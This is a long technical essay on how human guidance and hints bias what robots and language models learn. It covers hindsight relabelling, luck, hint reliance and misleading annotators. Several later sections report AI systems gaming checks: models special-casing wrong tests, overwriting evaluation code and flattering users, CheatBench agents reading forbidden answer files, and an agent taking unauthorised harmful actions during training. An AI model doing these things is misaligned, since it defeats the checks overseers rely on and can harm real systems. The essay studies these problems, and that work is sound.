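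How often the guidance is correct can be a poor measure of how far to trust it. Golowich and Moitra give an example that works with ten actions, where one gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.95. Advice that predicts 0.95 for every action is wrong about only one, but it is useless because it doesn't show which action is best. Advice that is wrong about one of the other nine can be almost as good as perfect advice. Similarly, a goal selector could get 99% of comparisons right and still delay the robot for a long time if its mistakes are about the only door out of the room.

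## Whether guidance reaches the final policy through the data

Torne and colleagues call HuGE's policies "unbiased" because the policy loss contains no human scores. But people's answers still affect which examples go into that loss. If guidance makes the robot try one action much more often than another, the policy may learn to prefer that action even if it isn't better.

### A risky door and a safe door

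Suppose the robot stands between two doors to the target room and has one move left. The risky door sticks nine times in ten, and the safe door always opens. After hindsight relabelling, an attempt that gets through becomes an example of how to reach the target. If the door sticks, the attempt becomes an example of how to reach the spot in front of that door, so the data about the target doesn't include the failure.

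In 1,000 attempts split equally between the doors, the robot gets through the risky door about 50 times and through the safe door 500 times. A policy that imitates these 550 successes picks the safe door 91% of the time and reaches the target 92% of the time. If people find the risky door more promising and their guidance sends 900 of the 1,000 attempts there, the robot gets through the risky door 90 times and the safe door 100 times. A policy that imitates these 190 successes picks the safe door only 53% of the time and reaches the target 57% of the time.

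A learner that estimates each action's success rate doesn't have this problem. It divides successes by attempts, gets about 10% for one door and 100% for the safe door, and picks the safe door in both cases.

| Attempts at the risky door | Successes, risky door | Successes, safe door | Success rate after imitation | Success rate after comparing the doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 500 | 92% | 100% |
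| 90% | 90 | 100 | 57% | 100% |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 18% | 100% |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, neither learner has any evidence that the safe door works. (The table assumes that the second learner sticks with a door it has seen open.)

These figures also assume that the imitating policy samples its actions. If it always took its most probable action, it would pick the safe door when guidance sent less than about 91% of attempts to the risky one, and the risky door otherwise.

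### What imitating successes guarantees

Let β(a) be the probability that the robot tries action a while collecting data, and q(a) the probability that a then reaches the goal. Imitating the successes gives the policy

π(a) = β(a)q(a) / Σ β(b)q(b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Guidance changes β, so it changes π, even though it appears nowhere in the loss.

The guided attempts succeeded 19% of the time, so 57% is a large improvement. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this update, if carried out exactly, never makes a policy worse than the one that collected the data. The relative gain depends on how much the success rates of the tried actions vary. In a one-step task, it equals the variance of those rates divided by the square of their average. The policy therefore barely changes when the rates are similar. In Russo's example, one option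 succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and a single update closes only 1% of the gap between picking at random and always picking the better option.

The guarantee is relative to the guided behaviour, so worse guidance means a lower starting point. Repeating the update can make up for that if the policy gathers its own data each time. In the example, the odds of picking the safe door grow tenfold per round, and the success rate goes from 57% to 93% to 99%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, such rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. If guidance completely ruled out an action at the start, later rounds never bring it back.

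Convergence can be slow when the alternatives succeed at similar rates. If the risky door opened 95% of the time, the policy would need about 70 rounds to reach 99% success. HuGE also keeps its old examples, which slows the correction. With equal amounts of guided and new data, the second round in the original example reaches 84% success instead of 93%.

### Learning about one goal from attempts at another

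HuGE also trains on all goals at once, and the robot usually heads for a breadcrumb state instead of the target. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that hindsight imitation in this setting is equivalent to averaging the robot's behaviour over attempts at every goal, then reweighting the actions by how often each one led to the goal in question. The reweighting improves the policy, but the averaging can worsen it by more. In an example with two goals, one round made the policies about 13% worse. The paper proves that further rounds can keep lowering performance, and that neither more data nor a more powerful network solves the problem.

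The two doors show how people's preferences for places could cause this. In this example, the policy has already learned to take the safe door whenever it heads for the target. People like the spot in front of the risky door, so 90% of attempts head there. In one in ten of those attempts, the door gives way and the robot stumbles into the target room, and relabelling turns the attempt into a demonstration of how to reach the target. If each round trains only on the newest data, success at reaching the target falls from 100% to 57%, then 42%, then 34%. The first drop is the same as before, but success keeps falling because guidance keeps sending the robot away from the target. If half of the attempts headed for the target, success would settle at 90%.

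This decline is less likely if people recognise the target once the robot has been there, because the robot will then head for it more often. Averaging is harmless when different goals call for similar actions, or when attempts at different goals pass through different places. Eysenbach and colleagues give a modified method that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

### When the guidance drops out

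Dividing each action's successes by its attempts would make the final policy independent of guidance, because β(a)q(a)/β(a) is just q(a). This works only if β(a) isn't zero, so the learner needs good coverage of every action that might be best. If guidance sends 90% of attempts to the risky door and the robot makes only ten attempts, there is a 35% chance that it never tries the safe one.

Guidance also becomes harmless in the one-step task if each action either always reaches the goal or never does. The actions that never reach it drop out of the examples, so guidance affects only which of the successful actions the policy prefers.

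Another option is to divide each success by the probability that the robot would try that action. The imitating policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to q(a), and it succeeds 92% of the time wherever guidance sent the robot. This removes the influence of guidance, but the policy still copies the occasions when the risky door opened by luck.

With many steps, predictable outcomes aren't quite enough. Suppose the robot is next to an open door and the data contain two successful trajectories. In one, the robot goes straight through. In the other, it steps left, returns to its position next to the door and then goes through. Of the three examples at that position, two go through the door and one steps left. A policy whose only inputs are the robot's position and the goal will therefore step left a third of the time. Given three moves, it fails one time in nine, although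 both trajectories in the data succeeded. Adding the number of moves remaining as an input would prevent this, because the robot always goes through in the data when it has one move remaining. The policy of Ghosh and colleagues has that input, but HuGE's does not. If guidance often sends the robot to the spot on the left, detours make up more of the data and the failures become more common.

HuGE therefore meets some of the conditions better than others. Its random actions and selection rule help with coverage, but it imitates successes, so it depends on predictable outcomes. The physics simulators used for its simulated tasks usually behave predictably, so its good results there are little evidence of how it handles luck. A real robot, with wheels that slip and a gripper that sometimes drops a sock, is a harder test of whether HuGE is "unbiased". Action biasing and CueLearner estimate the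 value of actions from a task reward, which makes them less sensitive to how often guidance chose each action.

### Luck

Decision transformers are policies that take a desired return as an input, much as HuGE's policy takes a goal, and learn by imitating past trajectories that earned that return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail however much data there is. In its gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two others give random rewards that are lower on average. The data contain all three actions equally often. Of the trajectories that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. With a desired return of 1, a policy that imitates these trajectories earns −0.17 on average.

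Paster and colleagues prove when this kind of imitation can reach a goal reliably. Knowing that a trajectory reached the goal must give no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The risky door does not meet this condition, because it opens in 10% of all attempts but 100% of those that reached the target. The theorem also assumes that the policy sees everything that has happened so far in the episode.

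Their remedy, ESPER, works in three stages:

1. A network sorts trajectories into groups, and training penalises it if the groups reveal anything about luck.
2. A second network predicts the average return of each group.
3. The policy learns to imitate actions given that average, instead of the return that a particular trajectory happened to get.

A good grouping would put all attempts at the risky door in one group, with an average of 0.1, and all attempts at the safe door in another, with an average of 1. Asking for an average of 1 then selects only the safe door. The table shows results on three tasks with random outcomes, where the best possible average is 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates the values of actions and is designed to make cautious estimates for rarely tried ones.

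| Task | Imitation given the return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Estimating values solved the simple task, as it does with the two doors, but did worse than plain imitation in Connect Four. So a method that would be independent of guidance in theory can still learn poorly.

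A small amount of randomness may not matter much. Štrupl, Szehr and Faccio (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, prove that for methods of this family, as an environment gets closer to being fully predictable, the learned policy's success at reaching goals approaches what it would be with no randomness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a related 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that imitation based on returns recovers the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to one best action. Methods that estimate values can work under weaker assumptions.

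### Learning from another agent's data

Estimating values is harder when something else chooses the actions. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved. Only that kitten developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) recreates this setup in software. An active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its experience, while a passive agent with the same design trains on the same data in the same order but never chooses an action during training.

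The passive agent usually failed to learn properly from data that had been enough to train its twin. Across 57 games, the two agents rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations on average. In another test, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from data that the frozen original kept producing. The copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

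Ostrovski and colleagues trace the problem mainly to actions that the active agent rarely tries. A table would keep a separate success rate for each door, but a neural network extrapolates from common actions to rare ones and can badly overrate them. An active agent corrects the estimate when it tries the overrated action and fails, but a passive agent can't try it. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active one took more random actions. Giving the passive agent a larger store of past experience mostly delayed its decline.

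This is a reason not to let guidance choose every action. A robot that shares much of its control with a person, or that people constantly correct, is in nearly the same position as the passive agent. CueLearner's agent chooses its own actions in every second episode, so it can test its estimates. HuGE's robot uses its own policy to reach each breadcrumb state, and people influence only the destination. The experiment doesn't measure how much of its own practice an agent needs, but it shows that leaving the reward unchanged doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the right values.

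### Hint reliance in language models

When a language model writes an answer, the environment only appends each token to the text, so there is no luck of the kind that opens a sticky door. Guidance can still affect what the model learns, because a hint changes how the model writes as well as whether it gets the answer right. POPE and PrefixRL give some evidence in both directions. On one problem, a model's unaided answers resembled the approach in the human prefix, but another model gradually stopped using a theorem that was common in its prefixes.

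*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to measure the dependence. Suppose a model answers problem x with a hint h. The *hint reliance* of an answer y is

ρ(y) = log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x),

which is how much more probable the text is with the hint than without it, on a log scale. Let ρ be the average of this over the correct answers that the model writes with the hint. If the model succeeds with probability p_h with the hint and p without it, then

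p ≥ p_h e^(−ρ).

The proof takes a few lines. Write P_h(y) and P(y) for the probability of answer y with and without the hint. Among correct answers written with the hint, y has probability P_h(y)/p_h, so

−ρ = Σ (P_h(y)/p_h) log(P(y)/P_h(y)),

where the sum runs over those correct answers. This is an average of logarithms. The logarithm's curve bends downward, so an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

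−ρ ≤ log Σ (P_h(y)/p_h)(P(y)/P_h(y)) = log (Σ P(y) / p_h) ≤ log(p/p_h).

The last step holds because the probabilities of these correct answers without the hint add up to at most p. Taking exponentials and multiplying by p_h gives the bound.

Suppose a problem has only two correct answers. With the hint, the model writes the first 40% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Without it, the model writes them 1% and 4% of the time. The reliance is log 40 = 3.69 for the first answer and log 2.5 = 0.92 for the second. The first answer makes up four-fifths of the successes with the hint, so their average reliance is 3.13. The bound gives p ≥ 0.5 × e^(−3.13), or 2.2%, and the true value is 5%.

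Both sides of the inequality describe the same model at the same moment, so the bound doesn't prove that training with a hint will improve the model's unaided answers, but it does limit how far apart the success rates with and without the hint can be. If training raises p_h to 90% and lowers ρ to 1, the model must solve the problem without the hint at least 33% of the time.

A hint that helps a lot also can't have a low total reliance. If it raises success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, ρ must be at least log 500, or about 6.2.

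### Training with the hint in the prompt

The paper uses this measure in a method called HiLL, which trains one model to write hints and another to solve problems. When all eight of the solver's attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver then tries the problem eight times with each hint. A hint earns more reward if it leads to a mixture of right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs, and less if the right answers rely heavily on it. The solver trains on the attempts made with the best hint.

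The hint stays in the prompt during this update, as the prefix does in POPE, so any improvement on prompts without the hint has to come from generalisation.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.1% after ordinary GRPO, 42.7% with HiLL when the reward ignored hint reliance, and 44.2% with the full method, which penalizes hint reliance. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 21.9%, 23.7% and 24.6% under the same three methods. HiLL took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per training step as GRPO. The penalty also made the hints shorter and less mathematical. For a problem about a moving line segment, the full method produced an 18-word hint to introduce a parameter and later eliminate it. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up the coordinates and equations.

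In practice, HiLL divides an answer's reliance by its number of tokens so that long answers don't automatically look worse, but this loses the guarantee. A reliance of 0.01 per token reduces HiLL's reward by only about 3%, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10, and the bound is then only about 1/22,000 of the success rate with the hint.

The average per token can also miss a hint that gives away the result, since that may change the probability of only a few tokens near the end. One of the hints that the paper prints as conceptual tells the solver to expect a length "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25. (The solver still got it right only 13% of the time.)

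### Training with the hint removed

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, also generate answers with a hint, but they delete the hint from the prompt for the training update, so the model is trained as if it had written the answers without one. The model, also called Beacon, answers questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. If all eight of its attempts at a problem fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the problem, and a second step turns a correct solution into a hint that leaves out the answer. Beacon then tries eight more times with the hint.

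This closely resembles hindsight relabelling, except that the prompt is changed instead of the goal. Removing the hint leaves the answers just as correct, but training then directly teaches the model to do without the hint what it did because of it. Although guidance still supplies none of the reward, it has shaped the text the model learns to produce.

The size of each update limits this effect. GRPO multiplies a token's advantage by a ratio of new to old probability. Beacon computes the new probability without the hint and the old one with it:

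r = π_new(token | x, earlier text) / π_old(token | x, h, earlier text).

OC-GRPO uses the same kind of ratio to give less weight to successes that depended on a prefix. As a result, the tokens in a correct answer that depended most on the hint have the least influence on training.

Adding hints to GRPO raised Beacon's average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6%. When training also rewarded the model for using tools only where needed, hints raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 59.0%. These tests compare training with and without hints, so they don't show whether removing the hint works better than leaving it in.

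### Faster learning and narrower transfer

A model can do well on its training problems but get worse at others. To measure how far learning carries over, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 64 programming problems. They then tested it on the original problems, the same problems in another programming language, the same tasks with a new story, different problems of the same type, and unrelated problems.

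One study compared ordinary GRPO with two versions that added a hint during training, either the solution in outline code or its key idea. To keep the comparison fair, each version was trained until it solved about 60% of the original problems. This took 60 steps with the key idea, 70 with the outline, and 170 without hints. All three then did about equally well on translated and rewritten versions of those problems. Both versions with hints did worse than ordinary GRPO on different problems of the same type and on unrelated ones.

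Zhang and colleagues suggest that hints make successes easier to find but tie the learning more closely to the particular problems. Another possible explanation is that the models with hints had less than half as much practice when training stopped. Ordinary GRPO's score on unrelated problems tended to rise with practice, from 29% when it solved about 40% of the training problems to 37% when it solved about 80%. Comparing the models after equal numbers of steps would help separate the two explanations.

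HiLL, in contrast, improved results outside the subject it trained on. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.0% on two benchmarks of mostly non-mathematical questions with HiLL, compared with 47.4% with GRPO. HiLL used about 15,000 training problems instead of 64, gave hints only after every attempt at a problem had failed, and penalised reliance on hints. Any of these differences might explain why its gains transferred better.

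### Learning to cheat from honest answers

The steps Beacon uses to pass on a helpful hint can also pass on a harmful one. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to cheat by writing a special case for the wrong one. When they added an instruction encouraging this, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

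They then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the ones a language model picked out as honest, and looked through many of these themselves. This left 146 honest answers. When they trained the model on these answers with the original instruction still in the prompt, it cheated less on new problems of the same kind. When they trained it on the same answers with the instruction deleted, it cheated more than it had before training, even though every answer was honest.

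The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. Some considered a special case and then rejected it. The filter checked only the code and left this reasoning in, so the model learned to think about passing the tests even when it wasn't asked to.

Training on the same 146 answers without the instruction increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with. For a model that cheats most of the time, the honest endings may matter more than the suspicious reasoning. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Hidden statistical patterns in the answers that only a model of the same origin picks up therefore can't fully explain the effect, though they could add to it in GPT-4o-mini,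 where it was strongest.

Critics raised several objections:

- The filter might have missed some cheating. The researchers did find two or three such answers by hand and removed them, and the small dataset made careful checking possible.
- Filtering might favour problems where cheating is awkward, so that the model talks about it without doing it. The model could then learn that such talk is normal.
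- Nobody had trained a model on the code alone. If the effect disappeared without the reasoning, that would confirm the proposed cause.
- The researchers reported that honest answers without the instruction led to nearly as much cheating as cheating answers with it. That comparison is hard to interpret, because keeping the instruction may teach a model to cheat only when told to.

Some people also found the result unsurprising, because developers already use the same steps on purpose to make a model behave as if a useful instruction were always present. The researchers agreed that one could expect a push in this direction, but not that one could expect it to outweigh training only on honest endings. They tested only this one kind of coding task, and they don't think the mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat.

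The experiment shows that, in guided training generally, checking outcomes doesn't remove the influence of guidance. A correct final answer is weak evidence of which habits came with it. When the hint comes from a verified solution, those habits are probably useful, but the check on the final answer would pass them even if they weren't.

### Recontextualization

The same mechanism works in reverse. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a 2026 conference paper, has models write answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the models on those answers as if the instructions had permitted misbehaviour. The model learns to behave well even when a prompt permits misbehaviour. The paper reports that this reduced four kinds of misbehaviour that a faulty reward would encourage: tailoring chat answers to the scoring criteria,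 writing special cases to pass wrong tests, overwriting the code that evaluates the model, and flattering the user.

In tests where the reward favoured answers that exploited a scoring rule, using the same prompt to generate answers and to train on them increased the exploitation, even when the prompt discouraged it. Exploitation fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the one used to generate the answers.

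Recontextualization sometimes made models slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because training repeatedly showed them an instruction such as "lie to the user" followed by an honest answer. It also helps little when the reward is already good. In one test, where the reward system included a lie detector with a 95% detection rate, ordinary training reduced the share of deceptive answers to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization.

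With a weaker detector that caught 70% of lies, recontextualization at first looked much better than ordinary training, but part of the benefit came from a side effect of the update rule. The ratio of new to old probabilities often fell outside the range that GRPO allows, so many answers had no effect on training, which kept the model closer to its original behaviour. Randomly chosen, unrelated instructions worked about as well in that setting. Beacon's ratio also compares probabilities under two different prompts, so a test with irrelevant hints would show how much of its improvement comes from the hints' content.

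## What happens when the guidance is consistently wrong

Random mistakes in people's answers partly cancel out. When most people make the same mistake, though, the goal selector learns it more firmly the more they repeat it.

Suppose everyone sees that (3, 5), just below the second door in the four rooms, is a better place to explore from than the spot against the wall beneath the target. A software fault then flips 40% of their answers at random, so 60% still favour the door. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap between the two scores of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the fault flips half the answers, the gap is zero. Random error therefore moves the robot toward uniform exploration, which is slow but doesn't favour the wrong place.

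Now suppose the software works, but 90% of people overlook the wall. The gap is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in the wrong direction.

| | 40% of answers flipped at random | 90% of people prefer the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.4 in favour of the door | 2.2 in favour of the wall |
| Door choices to wall choices, α = 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Door choices to wall choices, α = 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 1 to 81 |
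| Chance that most of 11 answers are wrong | 25% | 99.97% |
| Chance that most of 101 answers are wrong | 2% | almost 100% |

Collecting more labels fixes the first problem and only confirms the second.

An algorithm that allows for human error can fail in the same way if it assumes that the errors are independent. In their survey of human guidance, Zhang and colleagues describe a method called Advise, in which trainers call an action right or wrong and each judgement is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

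C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 0.8 and nine out of ten people approve of a bad action, Δ is 8 and the formula gives a 99.998% probability that the action is good. The formula treats the ten judgments as independent evidence, even when all ten people looked at the same misleading picture.

### A dead end that looks close

On the ten-by-ten grid with the target at (8, 8), suppose the last door is between (5, 7) and (6, 7). The table assumes that people judge by straight-line distance, that their scores settle at those distances, and that α is 1.

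| Visited place | Moves to the target | Straight-line distance | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2), the start | 11 | 6.0 | 4.0% |
| (8, 5), against the wall beneath the target | 11 | 3.0 | 81.0% |
| (6, 3), next to the first door | 9 | 5.4 | 7.5% |
| (4, 3), in the bottom left room | 8 | 6.4 | 2.7% |
| (3, 5), just below the second door | 6 | 5.8 | 4.8% |

The robot goes to the spot against the wall four times in five, even though the route from there to the target is no shorter than the route from the start. It picks the most useful place 4.8% of the time, compared with 20% under uniform exploration.

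The scores also discourage progress. Going from the first door into the bottom left room raises the straight-line distance from 5.4 to 6.4. Even at (5, 7), one step from the last door, the distance is 3.2, so people would still prefer the wall. Their answers help only once the robot is in the target room. Until then, the robot depends on unlikely choices and lucky random steps. HuGE never rules out a visited place, so the robot should reach the target room eventually, but the delay can be very long.

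A goal selector can give good scores to states on the wrong side of a wall even if people judge those states correctly. The correct score changes abruptly at the wall, and a neural network that fits a smooth function may extend the target room's good scores past it. Torne and colleagues gave their network extra inputs, called Fourier features, to help it fit such jumps. Their simulated annotator already accounted for the walls, and the noise they added was random, so their robustness result doesn't cover a mistake that all annotators share.

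### How real teachers err

There is some evidence that people lean toward straight lines. In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) analysed about 550,000 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. They compared two explanations for why people don't take the shortest route. One is that people misjudge the length of each street at random. The other is that they prefer streets that point toward their destination, so a street's penalty is its length times the angle between it and the straight line to the destination.

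The direction model fit better for 68% of walks between places 150 metres apart and for 53% of walks between places one kilometre apart. People also tended to take different routes there and back, and this held across pedestrians. Random misjudgements of length would not produce this pattern.

This is only an analogy, since the pedestrians were walking through streets, not comparing two pictures. Many of their detours were also small, such as a route of 938 metres instead of 935. Real people also guided robots through the four rooms successfully, so they presumably noticed the walls most of the time. A shared mistake is more likely when the pictures don't show the obstacle, as with a locked cabinet.

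Teachers also change their standards as the learner improves, which is the problem COACH was meant to solve. To demonstrate this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In earlier episodes, some people saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a safe but indirect route, and some saw it take the best route. In the last episode, every dog took the safe, indirect route, and people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

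| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

A model that predicts approval from the state and action alone can't represent a change in what the trainer wants. If it learned from early praise for a mediocre action, it may keep recommending that action after the trainer has stopped wanting it. This should affect HuGE's comparisons less, because people judge both states at the same moment and against the same goal.

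Feedback also arrives late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a reaction could come 6 to 24 decisions after the one it was about. Without a correction, the credit consistently goes to later actions, so their algorithm shifts each reaction back by a fixed number of steps.

Many trainers are also too generous. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) reports significantly more positive than negative spoken feedback. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot moving a soft toy, half of which showed clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative reactions was 1.7 for a robot with a plain face and 2.7 for one with a cute face, although the difference was not statistically significant.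 They cite an earlier study by Knox and Stone in which 17% of trainers kept praising a program that was playing Tetris very badly.

Overly generous guidance matters most when praise is the reward, because the agent can then go round in circles collecting it. When people compare two states instead, being equally generous to both doesn't change which one they prefer. But if they all overlook walls, the error doesn't cancel out, because it favors one state over the other.

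Eggers and colleagues also tried a remedy. When a trainer praises too many bad actions, their program starts randomly turning some of the praise into criticism. In a small grid world, this helped the agent when the trainer was too generous. But the program uses the environment's own reward to decide which actions are bad, so it needs a source of truth other than the trainer.

### Places that nobody compares

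In HuGE, people answer questions only about places the robot has visited. In the four-rooms task, these places come from the last 10 steps of each 50-step episode, using only the most recent 1,000 episodes. This keeps the questions on places the robot is currently exploring, but it also means a wrong answer affects which questions people get later.

Suppose recent episodes end at the five places in the proportions above, and the system picks two episodes at random for each question. About 66% of the questions then compare two spots near the wall, and only 8% compare the wall with the place below the second door. People could answer all the questions about two spots near the wall correctly without revealing that the robot should be elsewhere.

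Someone who can see that the robot needs to go through the door on the left also has no way to say so, and can only pick a picture or skip the question. A demonstration or a verbal correction could supply that information but would take more effort.

The score for a room the robot has never entered is extrapolated from other rooms. If that score is too pessimistic, the robot has less reason to explore near the entrance, and people are less likely to be asked a question whose answer would correct the score.

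### A badly chosen goal

Keeping guidance out of the training objective doesn't help if the objective is wrong. Suppose an engineer counts any position in the grid within three squares of the target as success. The spot at (8, 5) qualifies because it is three squares away when measured through the wall. A robot trained on that success reward could learn to stop there. HuGE trains on relabelled goals instead, but the engineer might still end training after seeing the robot pass the test at the wall.

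Automatic checks of a language model's work have similar gaps. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on tasks where they could find and use material they clearly weren't meant to use. In one task, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. Average cheating rates across ten task categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Telling the agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it.

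The benchmark tests finished agents, so it doesn't measure what guided exploration would teach them. But a check that scores only the coordinates would give the same reward to the agent that read the file and the one that studied the photograph. A guided prefix that demonstrates honest work might make cheating less common during training, but the check would still reward any cheating that occurred.

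Separating guidance from the objective makes it harder to correct an agent that exploits a loophole. A person who notices the problem could mark the agent down if their judgement were the reward. If they can only influence exploration, they can send the agent elsewhere for a while, but the loophole still earns full reward, so someone also has to be able to change the goal or the check.

### Damage and sabotage

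Exploration can also cause harm that the final policy never repeats. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a language-model agent that took unauthorised and harmful actions on real computer systems during training. A robot can break something or fall while exploring.

Consistently wrong guidance can make this more likely by sending the robot back to the same hazard. Suppose the misleading spot is at the top of a staircase, and each burst of random actions there has a 1% chance of making the robot fall. Relabelling the trajectory afterwards can't undo any damage from the fall. If the robot explores uniformly among five places for 100 episodes, it visits the stairs about 20 times and has an 18% chance of falling. With 81 visits, as in the table above, the chance is 56%.

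Zhang and colleagues describe one protection, in which a person watches the agent and blocks catastrophic actions while a classifier learns to recognise them. At first, the person must watch constantly, which occasional guidance is supposed to make unnecessary.

An open crowd could also mislead the robot on purpose. If 88% of honest answers favour the door, false answers have to make up a little over 43% of the total to make the scores favour the wall. HuGE's volunteers gave 2,678 answers in the kitchen. With that many honest answers, an attacker would need about 2,040 false ones, which one person could produce in just over two hours at the volunteers' speed. A limit of 30 answers per person would force the attacker to use 68 accounts to submit that many. An attacker who lied only about the wall would need fewer false answers.

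HuGE's results provide little evidence about deliberate sabotage, because Torne and colleagues recruited acquaintances of the project's collaborators. GEAR's screening questions would catch careless workers, but a saboteur could answer the obvious ones honestly and lie about the rest. If the guidance affects only exploration, sabotage would probably just delay learning, but an attacker who knows where the stairs are could steer a robot down them.

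### Misleading hints in language-model training

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* tests most directly how wrong guidance affects language models. Its method, PieceHint, gives a model critical steps from a correct solution as hints during training. To find those steps, a stronger model divides the solution into steps and rates their importance. The researchers corrupted this process in several ways, including giving hints that contradicted each other or the solution, though the paper doesn't explain exactly how. They then evaluated the model without hints. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two mathematics benchmarks.

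| Hints during training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Most important steps | 54.5 | 91.3 |
| Half of the hints corrupted | 52.8 | 90.3 |
| Contradictory hints | 50.6 | 88.9 |
| Steps picked at random | 49.2 | 88.2 |
| First half of the solution | 46.8 | 86.3 |
| Original model, before this training | 44.0 | 88.5 |

With contradictory hints, the model still gained 6.6 points on AIME, compared with 10.5 with good hints. On MATH500, almost all of the gain disappeared. The researchers attribute the model's resilience to the check on the final answer, which doesn't reward the model for following a hint to a wrong answer.

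That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Contradictory hints did slightly better than correct steps picked at random, and clearly better than the correct first half of the solution. Either the corruption was mild, or the choice and amount of help mattered more than whether it was true. The paper gives no margins of error, and AIME has only 30 problems. The paper's "no hints" row has the same scores as the original model, so it doesn't show what ordinary training without hints would have achieved.

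The setup also limited the damage. PieceHint gives a problem at most three hints and removes one after every two rounds of 16 attempts at that problem, so none remain after six rounds. It also selects problems that the model already solves 10% to 40% of the time. At a 10% success rate, 16 unaided attempts include at least one correct answer 81% of the time, so the model could often learn from its own successes. A model that never succeeds unaided couldn't do this. The corrupted hints also probably didn't all recommend the same wrong strategy, whereas 90% of annotators do in the dead-end example.

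In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), however, wrong hints given at evaluation lowered accuracy, especially when the hint was a more complex equation. This experiment measures how easily wrong hints mislead a model while it is answering, not what the model learns from practising with them. Neither experiment tests PrefixRL's guarantee, which requires every prefix to come from a correct solution.

### Checks a designer can run

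The most informative check is to train a second group of robots without guidance and keep everything else the same. For HuGE, this means setting α to zero. If the guided robots take longer to reach the target, the guidance is probably misleading them. *QuestA* (2025) made a similar comparison by training the same language model on the same problems with and without partial solutions, then testing both versions without them. The version trained with partial solutions did better whether it had one attempt or many.

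Comparing small groups of guided and unguided runs can mislead. If three of four guided runs succeed and only one of four unguided runs does, a difference at least that large in favour of guidance would appear about 24% of the time even if guidance had no effect. On a hard task, the unguided group may never succeed, so guidance that leads to a poor solution still looks good. If both groups have the same badly chosen goal, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

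Coverage measures can show problems earlier. A designer can divide the floor into regions, count how often each robot visits them, and look for regions that unguided robots reach and guided ones don't. For language models, a rough equivalent is the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. If that chance falls while single-attempt accuracy rises, the model may be losing alternative approaches.

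Counting visits can't reveal a room that no robot has found. It can also miss untried actions, since a robot might stand next to a door a thousand times without ever going through it, and the region would look well explored. Even when every region has some visits, the policy can still learn a preference from the data.

Disagreement among annotators is easy to measure, but it mainly reveals random error. A question where 90% of annotators favour a dead end looks more reliable than one where 60% favour the right answer. Asking people from different backgrounds helps only if they don't make the same mistake.

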